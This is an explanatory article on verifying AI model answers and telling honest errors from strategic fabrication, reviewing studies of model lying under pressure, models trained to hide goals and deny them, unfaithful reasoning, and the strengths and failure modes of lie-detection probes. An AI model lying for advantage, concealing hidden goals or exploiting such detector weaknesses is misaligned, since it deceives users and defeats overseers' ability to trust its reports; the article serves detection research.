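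Suppose model A answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, giving the same wrong answer each time it is asked the same question. Resampling A would catch none of these errors, so the operator asks model B each question once and flags every disagreement. B also disagrees with 90 of A's 900 correct answers. The table compares the results if B repeats 9.6% of A's errors and if it repeats 60%.

| | B repeats 9.6% | B repeats 60% |
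|---|---|---|
| Errors that survive the check | About 10 | 60 |
| Errors flagged | About 90 | 40 |
| Correct answers flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 50% | 31% |

Without the check, 10% of the answers would be wrong. B is valuable in the first case, but in the second the operator has to review 130 answers to find 40 errors, and most of A's errors remain.

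The operator needs the share of A's errors that B would repeat in a single answer, and neither percentage measures exactly that. Tan and colleagues' 9.6% counts an error only if the other model also repeats it in every sample. A single answer from B would also match some errors that B makes less consistently, so more than 9.6% would survive. Kim and colleagues' 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. If B correctly answers half of the questions that A got wrong and gives A's wrong answer to 60% of the rest, 30 of A's 100 errors survive. For models like these, the real figure probably lies between the two columns.

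### Panels, votes and debate

Adding more models to the panel helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

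where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. If further judges were equally correlated with the rest, no panel could be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On another dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. Unanimity was still useful on the first dataset, where the panel was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges gave the same label, but independent judges would have been right almost every time.

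These figures may exaggerate how many real mistakes the judges shared. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a panel of ten judges, which was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Model family, prompt style and training seed did not fully explain the shared errors.

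*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found open-ended maths, code and science questions that every model got wrong. No method of choosing among the models' answers can solve these questions. These joint failures were 2.5 to 8.3 times as common as correlations between pairs of models would suggest. When the same science questions were multiple-choice, almost none were answered wrongly by every model, perhaps because at least one of the 67 was likely to guess the right option.

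Xu and colleagues tested whether voting could reduce high-confidence errors, which they call delusions. One model answered a trivia question, three others answered it separately, and the system discarded the first model's answer if too few of the others matched it. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B as a share of all questions.

| Matching models required | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are wrong |
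|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 28.8% | 29% |
| At least 1 of 3 | 58.8% | 12.0% | 17% |
| At least 2 of 3 | 47.2% | 6.3% | 12% |
| All 3 | 31.1% | 2.7% | 8% |

Requiring all three models to match removed most of the errors, but it also discarded more than half of the correct answers.

The vote worked less well on confident errors. At least one other model gave the same wrong answer for 59% of Llama's delusions, compared with 35% of its other errors. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 70% and 28%. All four models in the experiment showed this pattern, which suggests that other models are most likely to share the errors a model makes most confidently.

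#### When models discuss their answers

Xu and colleagues call their method "multi-agent debating", but the models never saw one another's answers. In a real debate, each model reads the others' arguments and can revise its answer. This could help the pharmacist, because a model that has read the schedule correctly can quote the words "every other day".

Debate can also make models agree on a mistake. Suppose two of three models answer "three boxes" and the third correctly answers "two boxes". If the third model switches, the debate ends in unanimous agreement on the wrong answer, and an operator who sees only the final answers misses the disagreement that was the only sign of a problem. Experiments outside debates suggest this is a real risk. Plausible explanations made model judges accept more wrong answers, and models became more confident in an answer after seeing it in the conversation.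 People can behave similarly, as when bidders in Ariely and colleagues' auctions converged on prices that reflected a shared arbitrary anchor. None of these experiments shows how often debates go wrong. A simple precaution is to record each model's answer before the debate and check further if the answers differ.

### Looking up the answer

Retrieval gives a model documents before it answers. When Xu and colleagues supplied 20 relevant passages for each trivia question, retrieval corrected many errors that the vote could only discard. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 88.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 59.9% to 87.6% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 53.6% to 81.7% for Mistral 7B.

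Retrieval removed delusions, which are errors the model makes with high confidence, about as well as it removed other errors. This may be because the retrieved passages contain the same facts however confident the model is, whereas a second model used as a check may have learned the same misconception.

Retrieval works well for trivia questions because a short passage often contains the whole answer. It is less reliable when the sources contain the same mistake as the model. If a model learned a falsehood because many websites state it, a web search may return those same websites. Several pages that copied the claim from one another provide no more evidence than one. Retrieval wouldn't help the pharmacist much, because the prescription was already in the prompt and the model misread it.

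### Code, proofs and measurements

Some checks take their results from a program's output, a set of logical rules, a document or the physical world rather than from another model's opinion, so a misconception in training data can't directly change those results. But each check tests a specific claim, and the pharmacist's model can pass if its misreading has already shaped that claim.

| Check | What it can establish | How the misreading can pass |
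|---|---|---|
| Running code | What a program outputs for given inputs | The program correctly multiplies 84 days by two tablets |
| Proof checker | Whether a conclusion follows from formal assumptions | The proof correctly shows that 168 tablets require three boxes |
| Source lookup | What a document states | The packaging confirms that a box contains 60 tablets |
| Measurement | What happened in the case measured | After one day, the patient has taken two tablets on either reading |

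Running code is a good way to catch arithmetic mistakes and programs that crash or give the wrong output. Tests also compare the output with expected results. However, if the same model writes the program and the tests, both can contain the same misreading. If the model misreads a dose as two tablets a day in both, the program will pass a test that expects 14 tablets in a week.

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the assumptions and the rules of logic. This gives much stronger assurance than having a model read the argument, because fluent wording doesn't affect the result. But someone first has to translate the question into a formal statement. If that statement wrongly assumes that the patient takes two tablets every day, the checker will correctly accept a proof that three boxes are the fewest needed, even though the proof answers a different question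 from the one asked.

The translation therefore needs its own check. A person can write the formal statement from the original question without seeing the model's version, then compare the two. A person can also work through a small case by hand. In a week that starts with a dose on Monday, "every other day" means Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday, or eight tablets, but the model's formula gives 14. A second model could do either check, but it might misread the question in the same way.

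Measurement can expose a misreading without anyone checking the translation, if the two readings predict different results. After two weeks, a patient who follows the prescription will have taken 14 tablets, whereas the model calculated 28. Counting the leftover tablets would reveal the mistake, but only after the pharmacist had supplied the extra box.

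## Telling honest error from strategic fabrication

An external check can show that "three boxes" is wrong, but not why the model gave that answer. The model may have misread the prescription, or it may have read it correctly and overstated the quantity to sell more tablets. A single answer rarely contains enough evidence to tell which, and tests of a model's internal activations are not yet reliable enough to settle the question. Investigators can sometimes distinguish the two by changing the incentive and seeing whether the error changes too.

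### What separates them

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a model that wrongly tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could produce the same sentence for three different reasons. It might lack accurate information and produce a plausible claim. It might have mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it might have an objective that the user's false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged. Shi and colleagues call all three "deception" because they define the word by its effect on the reader, but only the last is strategic.

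Calling a falsehood strategic requires evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and chose the output for that reason. In practice, an investigator has to ask what the model represents as true, whether the falsehood serves an aim, and whether it would change if the model did not have that aim.

Nobody can directly observe what a model represents as true, so *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) uses indirect evidence. It credits a model with a belief if the prompt contains clear evidence for it, if the model states it once researchers remove the pressure to say otherwise, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. The rule about prompts gives the wrong result for the pharmacist's model. The prescription says "every other day", so the rule credits the model with that belief even if it misread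 the words, and classifies an honest misreading as a "knowing falsehood". The rule works only for models that read their prompts competently.

A falsehood can also be useful without being strategic. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect doing anything. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner thinks. Both benefit from misleading others, as does a poker player who bluffs, but only the poker player acts to change what someone believes. Likewise, the extra box benefits the pharmacy whether or not that benefit influenced the model's answer.

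### Cases in the middle

Some errors meet part of the standard for strategic fabrication. Simhi and colleagues found models that reliably knew an answer but got it wrong under a different prompt. In one example, a model named the wrong national animal for Greenland. The error contradicted what the model knew, but it served no obvious aim.

Models also invent details with no sign that they represent those details as false, as when the models in Ding and colleagues' visual puzzles described things that weren't on the screen. *AI Deception* (2025) discusses a proposal to call such output "bullshit", meaning output that is indifferent to the truth, and argues that even this can count as deception if it reliably brings a benefit, for example because users find the invented answers more engaging and the developer keeps the model for that reason. But in that case the developer is doing the selecting,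 and the model may be no more strategic than the stick insect.

In another middle case, a model writes reasoning to reach a suggested answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) describes a multiple-choice maths problem that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong by choosing E. When the user correctly hinted that the answer was B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. The reasoning is probably unfaithful, but there is no evidence that the model was trying to hide anything.

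The table compares these cases with the two clear ones.

| Case | Does the model represent the answer as false? | Does the falsehood serve an aim of the model's? | Does it change when the incentive or cue goes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread prescription | No | No | No |
| Error despite knowledge | Possibly | No sign of one | There may be no incentive to remove |
| Invented detail | No sign of it | No sign of one | There may be no incentive to remove |
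| Reasoning that fits a hint | No sign of it | Perhaps agreement with the user | Often |
| Conditioned response to a trigger | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Strategic fabrication | Yes | Yes | Usually |

A change in the answer when the incentive disappears is therefore not enough to establish fabrication, because hints and triggers produce the same pattern.

### Signs in the text

Human readers and software both struggle to infer from a trace how a model reached its answer. Angdembay and colleagues tested this on 1,304 traces from an existing benchmark, which people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Four models had written the traces while answering logic, general-knowledge, maths and biology questions. Under the more detailed of the benchmark's two labelling schemes, 340 traces were unfaithful, and 233 of these (69%) ended in a wrong answer. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the share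 was about 52%.

The researchers tried several automatic metrics. One tests whether deleting steps changes the answer, another measures how much the model's preferred answer shifts during the trace, and others check whether each step follows from the earlier text. Three of the metrics separated faithful from unfaithful reasoning moderately well when the answer was correct (AUROC 0.63 to 0.67). On wrong answers, none was detectably better than chance (0.47 to 0.55), though the data were too limited to rule out a small effect.

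The step-deletion metric treats a trace as faithful if deleting steps changes the answer. On correct answers, it was useful only when the researchers reversed this interpretation. A model that has solved a problem can often fill in a missing step, whereas a model that is justifying an answer it was given may depend on every line it wrote.

GPT-4o-mini did better as a judge. It read each question and trace without seeing the right answer, and had an AUROC of 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. Within the wrong answers of any single model, its AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.66. This was one small judge with one prompt, so a stronger judge might do better. The human annotators could probably see whether each answer was right, which may have influenced how they labeled the reasoning.

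These labels don't show whether unfaithful reasoning was strategic. A model that guesses and then writes a justification produces an unfaithful trace, though it may not be trying to mislead anyone. If a model plans a lie in its reasoning and then tells it, the trace is faithful. A perfect detector of unfaithful reasoning, if used to find lies, would therefore flag some honest errors and miss some lies. The study is good evidence that the text of a wrong answer reveals little about the process behind it, but it doesn't measure how well anyone can detect deliberate falsehoods.

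Smith and colleagues consider a stated intention to mislead in a trace to be generally unambiguous evidence of deception in current models. The absence of such a statement is weaker evidence against deception, since a model can leave out what influenced its answer.

### Removing the incentive

A stronger approach is to ask the same question with and without a reason to lie. Ren and colleagues do this in the MASK benchmark, which has more than 1,500 examples. Each includes a "pressure prompt" that makes a falsehood useful, such as a request for a press statement that the truth would undermine. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists other types of pressure, including asking a model to stand by an earlier falsehood or to supply made-up statistics.

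The researchers then ask neutrally about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two related questions. If the model's neutral answers are inconsistent, it counts as having no belief, so nothing it says under pressure counts as a lie. Otherwise, an answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answer, but not if it is evasive.

If the pharmacist's model answers "three boxes" both under pressure and when asked neutrally, MASK scores it as inaccurate but honest. In early 2025, Ren and colleagues reported results for ten well-known models, with lies in 27% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lowest share, and 63% for Grok 2, the highest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60).

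#### Innocent reasons for a change

The simplest alternative explanation is chance. Angdembay and colleagues collected problems that Llama got wrong without a hint and right with one, then asked them again without the hint. Llama solved 59% of them. Many of the hint's apparent effects could therefore have been ordinary variation between samples, so an investigator needs to repeat both versions of the question many times. Changing the prompt can also cause errors by itself, as it did in Simhi and colleagues' tests, where the prompts offered no reward for a wrong answer.

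Role-play is harder to rule out. Smith and colleagues discuss a MASK prompt in which the model plays a secret service agent and the President asks about a security breach at the agent's facility. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who was most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often named AI safety or machine-learning researchers. A model that treats a prompt as fiction may not be lying when it says something false, just as an actor on stage isn't.

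A prompt can also change what the model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it claimed to be Qwen and was hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's representation of its identity, then "I am Qwen" was an honest error, even though Gemini would have answered differently without the prompt. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by excluding prompts that present new evidence for the falsehood.

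The investigator could ask the model whether it lied. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers in a way that removed the pressure, and its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. But some models confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked models about four hidden behaviours they hadn't been trained to have, such as fabricating citations. Llama 3.3 70B confessed on 7 or 8 of the 40 questions about each behaviour, while two Qwen models confessed on at most one. A confession is therefore informative only if the investigator knows how often that model confesses falsely.

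### Reversing the incentive

If an error serves an aim, reversing the incentive should reverse or remove the error. Suppose a line in the pharmacist's prompt states that the branch earns a bonus for every box it sells, and the model answers "three boxes". The investigator then changes the line to reward selling fewer boxes. A model that misreads the schedule should still answer "three boxes", while a model that fabricates to earn the branch its bonus should switch to "two boxes" or even "one box".

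Reversing the incentive is more informative than removing it because a strategically fabricated answer should then move in a predictable direction. A distracting sentence might cause errors, but it shouldn't make the answers follow the incentive in both directions. Anchoring could still produce this pattern if talk of selling more boxes raises the estimate and talk of selling fewer lowers it. A conditioned response from training could also produce it.

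Smith and colleagues' dog suggests a test for this. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, the whining is probably a habit. The investigator could tell the model that the pharmacist will count the tablets before the patient leaves. The lie should stop if it depends on the model representing the pharmacist's beliefs, because it would no longer work, but should continue if it is a conditioned response. However, the new line may also make the model check its arithmetic more carefully, so an honest error could disappear too.

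A model can give wrong answers when it has an incentive to, without trying to deceive anyone. In one test that Smith and colleagues discuss, a user says that a correct answer would help them build a biological weapon and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so to disrupt their plan. The model seems to have been refusing while still following the instruction to give a letter. Faulty answer keys can also produce false evidence of deception. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check a later version of the test's dataset, it disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies.

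Some evaluations skip these comparisons and infer the model's intent from the situation. In *LH-Deception* (2025), a simulation of long tasks, an auditor labels a statement deceptive only if the model plausibly intended to mislead for advantage. But the paper treats any false statement related to the pressure as strategic. By that rule, an honest misreading would count as deceptive whenever it happened to benefit the model. The paper mentions a version without pressure as a possible baseline, which would show how many of these errors occur anyway.

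#### Telling a model to lie

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, express the comparison as probabilities:

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

"Lying intent" means that the prompt tells the model to lie or gives it a goal that lying would serve, such as selling a product no matter what. If a model is wrong 8% of the time normally and 95% of the time with such a prompt, then P(lying), the error rate with the prompt, is 95%. Some of those errors would have happened anyway, so the 87-point difference is a better measure of the prompt's effect. You can't tell from either number whether a particular wrong answer was a lie.

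Huan and colleagues then looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that produce lies. They found that disabling 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, which move information between parts of the text, reduced lying to about the level of hallucination. This suggests that an error is more likely to be honest if it persists when these heads are disabled. However, the researchers found the heads by explicitly telling the model to lie, and lies it produces without being told to might depend on different heads.

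| Test | Result that points to fabrication | Innocent explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ask neutrally, then under pressure | The answer is right neutrally and wrong under pressure | Chance, role-play, or a prompt that changes the model's belief |
| Reverse the incentive | The error changes direction | Anchoring, a conditioned response, or obedience to an implied instruction |
| Say that someone will check | The error disappears | The model reads more carefully |
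| Ask whether it lied | The model confesses | A tendency to say yes |
| Disable heads linked to lying | The error disappears | The change improves the answer in some other way |

### Probes for lying

Probes could help with the first question, what the model represents as true, because they don't rely on the model's self-reports. They work well on lies that researchers have asked for. Cooney and colleagues prompted 31 open-weight models to lie and tested four detectors on them, and all four did better on more capable models.

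The researchers then trained 13 models to lie about a hidden behaviour. One reasons that the user is female and so uses feminine grammar in translations, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. On these lies, the median balanced accuracy of the two probes and a classifier based on follow-up questions was 0.50–0.65, down from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies. Badly placed thresholds explain part of the fall, since AUROCs held up better, at 0.62–0.75.

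The fourth detector, a model that read the reasoning, scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had made the detector's task easier by discarding responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also fixed a discrepancy in how the code set the threshold for one of the probes, and found that it caught 73.2% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, rather than the 96% or more its developers had reported.

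#### What the probes detect

Many probes learn from pairs of prompts, one telling the model to be honest and one telling it to deceive, so they may detect the instruction rather than the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes that could still tell the two instructions apart when the model's reply asserted nothing. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector that separated instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely detected spontaneous deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a probe can be nearly perfect on data like its training data and worse than chance elsewhere.

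von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, demonstrated the problem with simple sums. They asked for 7 + 6 and told the model to put its answer in square brackets. The right answer appeared in the wrong format, as "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right format, as "[11]". On questions like this, all but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39 in Llama 3.3 70B. They mostly rated the false answers as more truthful, apparently because those answers obeyed the instruction.

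The same study tested role-play by having models answer as conspiracy theorists, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs. Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe had an AUROC of 0.901 when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant prompt, but 0.328 when both the true and false answers followed the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues built a probe that scored at least 0.9 in both conditions on all three models they tested. They trained it partly on questions where the prompt required the wrong answer, so that obedience to the prompt wouldn't predict truth. The probe flags a character's false statements as lies, which helps catch falsehoods but doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

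#### Better results with more varied data

Hollinsworth and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that probes can improve. They collected 163,016 varied conversations and trained probes on up to about 153,000 of them, then tested one probe on two models that researchers had given hidden goals. Both models denied having a particular goal, but only one of them was lying. The conversations had the same structure, so a reader couldn't identify the lies from the text. The probe separated the two kinds of denial with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report that their probes work well in a hidden-goal setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes had not.

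Hollinsworth and colleagues aim to detect knowing falsehoods, not intent. Their training labels also come mostly from facts in the prompt, so they can't distinguish a lie from a misreading of those facts.

To separate fabrication from honest error, an investigator needs to know how often a probe flags honest mistakes. Most benchmarks don't measure this, because they compare lies with honest statements that are true. Cooney and colleagues' prompted test includes only questions the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, and von Klinski and colleagues also discarded questions that the default assistant got wrong. A probe could do very well on both tests and still flag honest errors.

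Angdembay and colleagues came closer by training probes to separate faithful from unfaithful reasoning using only wrong answers. The probe had an AUROC of 0.67 on new traces from Llama 3.1 8B, but they found no clear signal in Qwen2.5 7B. They also tried to produce more training data by giving models the right answer and telling them to write a convincing justification. Probes could distinguish these instructed rationalisations from genuine solutions in all seven models tested. But when they applied the Llama probe trained on rationalisations to the human-labelled wrong answers, its average AUROC was 0.431, no better than chance.

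Probes trained on traces where a hint had changed the answer did somewhat better, with an average of 0.616 in Llama. They failed in Qwen when the hints came from maths problems, though an exploratory test with logic problems gave a small positive result. Instructed examples are the easiest to collect, but here they were the least useful for detecting unfaithful reasoning that the model had not been told to produce.

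#### From a probe's score to evidence

A probe with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate when false alarms have to be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%.

An alarm multiplies the odds of falsification by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of an alarm if the model is falsifying divided by the chance if it isn't. That ratio is about 28 at the 2% setting (56.8 ÷ 2) and about 19 at the 1% setting. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence. At the 1% setting, the probe raises no alarm on 81% of falsified cases and 99% of neutral ones, so the absence of an alarm multiplies the odds by only 0.82.

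These ratios would be misleading for the pharmacist because the false-alarm rates come from neutral turns, not mistakes. The probe also read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed transcripts from Gemini. It could detect information that GLM-4.7-Flash picked up from the transcripts, but not directly what Gemini represented as true.

### A procedure in order of cost

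An investigator should begin with cheap tests and stop when further evidence wouldn't change the response.

1. Confirm that the answer is false with evidence from outside the model.
2. Read the prompt and the trace for an aim that the falsehood could serve. If there is no plausible aim, treat it as an honest error.
3. Ask the question at least 20 times with the incentive and 20 times without it. Replace the incentive with a neutral sentence of similar length so that little else changes.
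4. Reverse the incentive. In a separate test, say that someone will check the answer.
5. If the model's activations are available, run a probe whose false-alarm rate on honest errors of the same kind is known.
6. Examine the training data and rewards for anything that could have taught the model to give this falsehood.

Suppose the pharmacist's model is given the prompt about a bonus for every box, and answers "three boxes" in 18 of 20 samples. Counting the tablets confirms that two boxes are enough. The investigator starts with odds of 1 to 20 that this is fabrication, and collects the evidence below. All the percentages are invented to show the method.

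| Evidence | Chance if fabrication | Chance if honest error | Likelihood ratio | Odds of fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 0.05 |
| The trace never mentions the bonus | 60% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| "Three boxes" falls to 8 of 20 with a sentence about opening hours instead | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.18 |
| With a bonus for fewer boxes, 9 answers are "three", 11 are "two" and none is "one" | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.27 |
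| A probe raises an alarm | 40% | 10% | 4 | 1.08 |

The investigator multiplies the odds by each ratio and gets final odds of 1.08 to 1, or a 52% chance of fabrication. If the investigator calls an answer a fabrication only above 95% and an honest error only below 5%, the verdict is "undetermined".

The neutral test is the strongest evidence in this case, but the model still makes the error in 8 of 20 samples when nobody gains from it. The reversed incentive is inconclusive because a model pursuing the new bonus might have answered "one box" or might have treated "two boxes" as enough.

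The result also depends heavily on the probe. The table is for a probe that flags 40% of fabrications and 10% of honest errors, a ratio of 4. Its balanced accuracy is 0.65, the same as the best probe's on Cooney and colleagues' trained liars. With the ratio of 28 from *AgentDecept*, the chance of fabrication would be about 88%. If the probe were useless on this kind of answer, the ratio would be 1 and the chance would be 21%. The investigator can't choose between these figures without testing the probe on known mistakes about prescriptions.

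Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the explanation. The two incentive tests use nearly the same prompt, so an odd reaction to one sentence could affect both. The calculation leaves out a conditioned response, in which sales language leads the model to give higher numbers without representing them as false. This would explain the neutral test result just as well as fabrication does. A sensible next test would be to tell the model that the pharmacist will count the tablets, because a conditioned response should persist despite the warning.

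### The cost of a wrong verdict

Honest error and strategic deception need different repairs. Shi and colleagues recommend better training signals and calibration for misleading output that isn't strategic. For strategic deception, they recommend constraining the model's objectives and limiting what it knows about its situation. If an investigator mistakes deception for honest error, the pharmacy may reword "every other day" and consider the problem solved while the model keeps overstating quantities for other drugs. If the investigator makes the opposite mistake, the developer may spend months looking for a hidden goal while the model keeps misreading prescriptions.

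Missing a lie is usually the more dangerous mistake, because a lie is better evidence of how the model will behave in future. Cooney and colleagues point out that a single harmful action may be a mistake that is unlikely to happen again, whereas evidence of a misaligned goal suggests that the model will try again.

A test sensitive enough to catch most fabrications may also flag many honest errors. Suppose that 10 of a model's 10,000 wrong answers are fabrications, and that a test catches 90% of fabrications and flags 5% of honest errors. It will flag 9 fabrications and about 500 honest errors, so fewer than 2% of the flagged answers will be fabrications. A developer who punished the model for every flagged answer would mostly be punishing honest errors.

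An operator doesn't need to reach a verdict before acting. If p is the chance of fabrication, precautions against it are worthwhile when

p > A ÷ (A + M)

where A is the cost of taking the precautions against an honest error, and M is the cost of failing to take them against a lie. If missing a lie is 50 times as costly, the threshold is about 2%, far below the 52% in the worked case and still below the 21% that remains if the probe is useless. The pharmacy could remove the bonus from the prompt and have a person count the tablets, both of which would also reduce the harm from an honest misreading.
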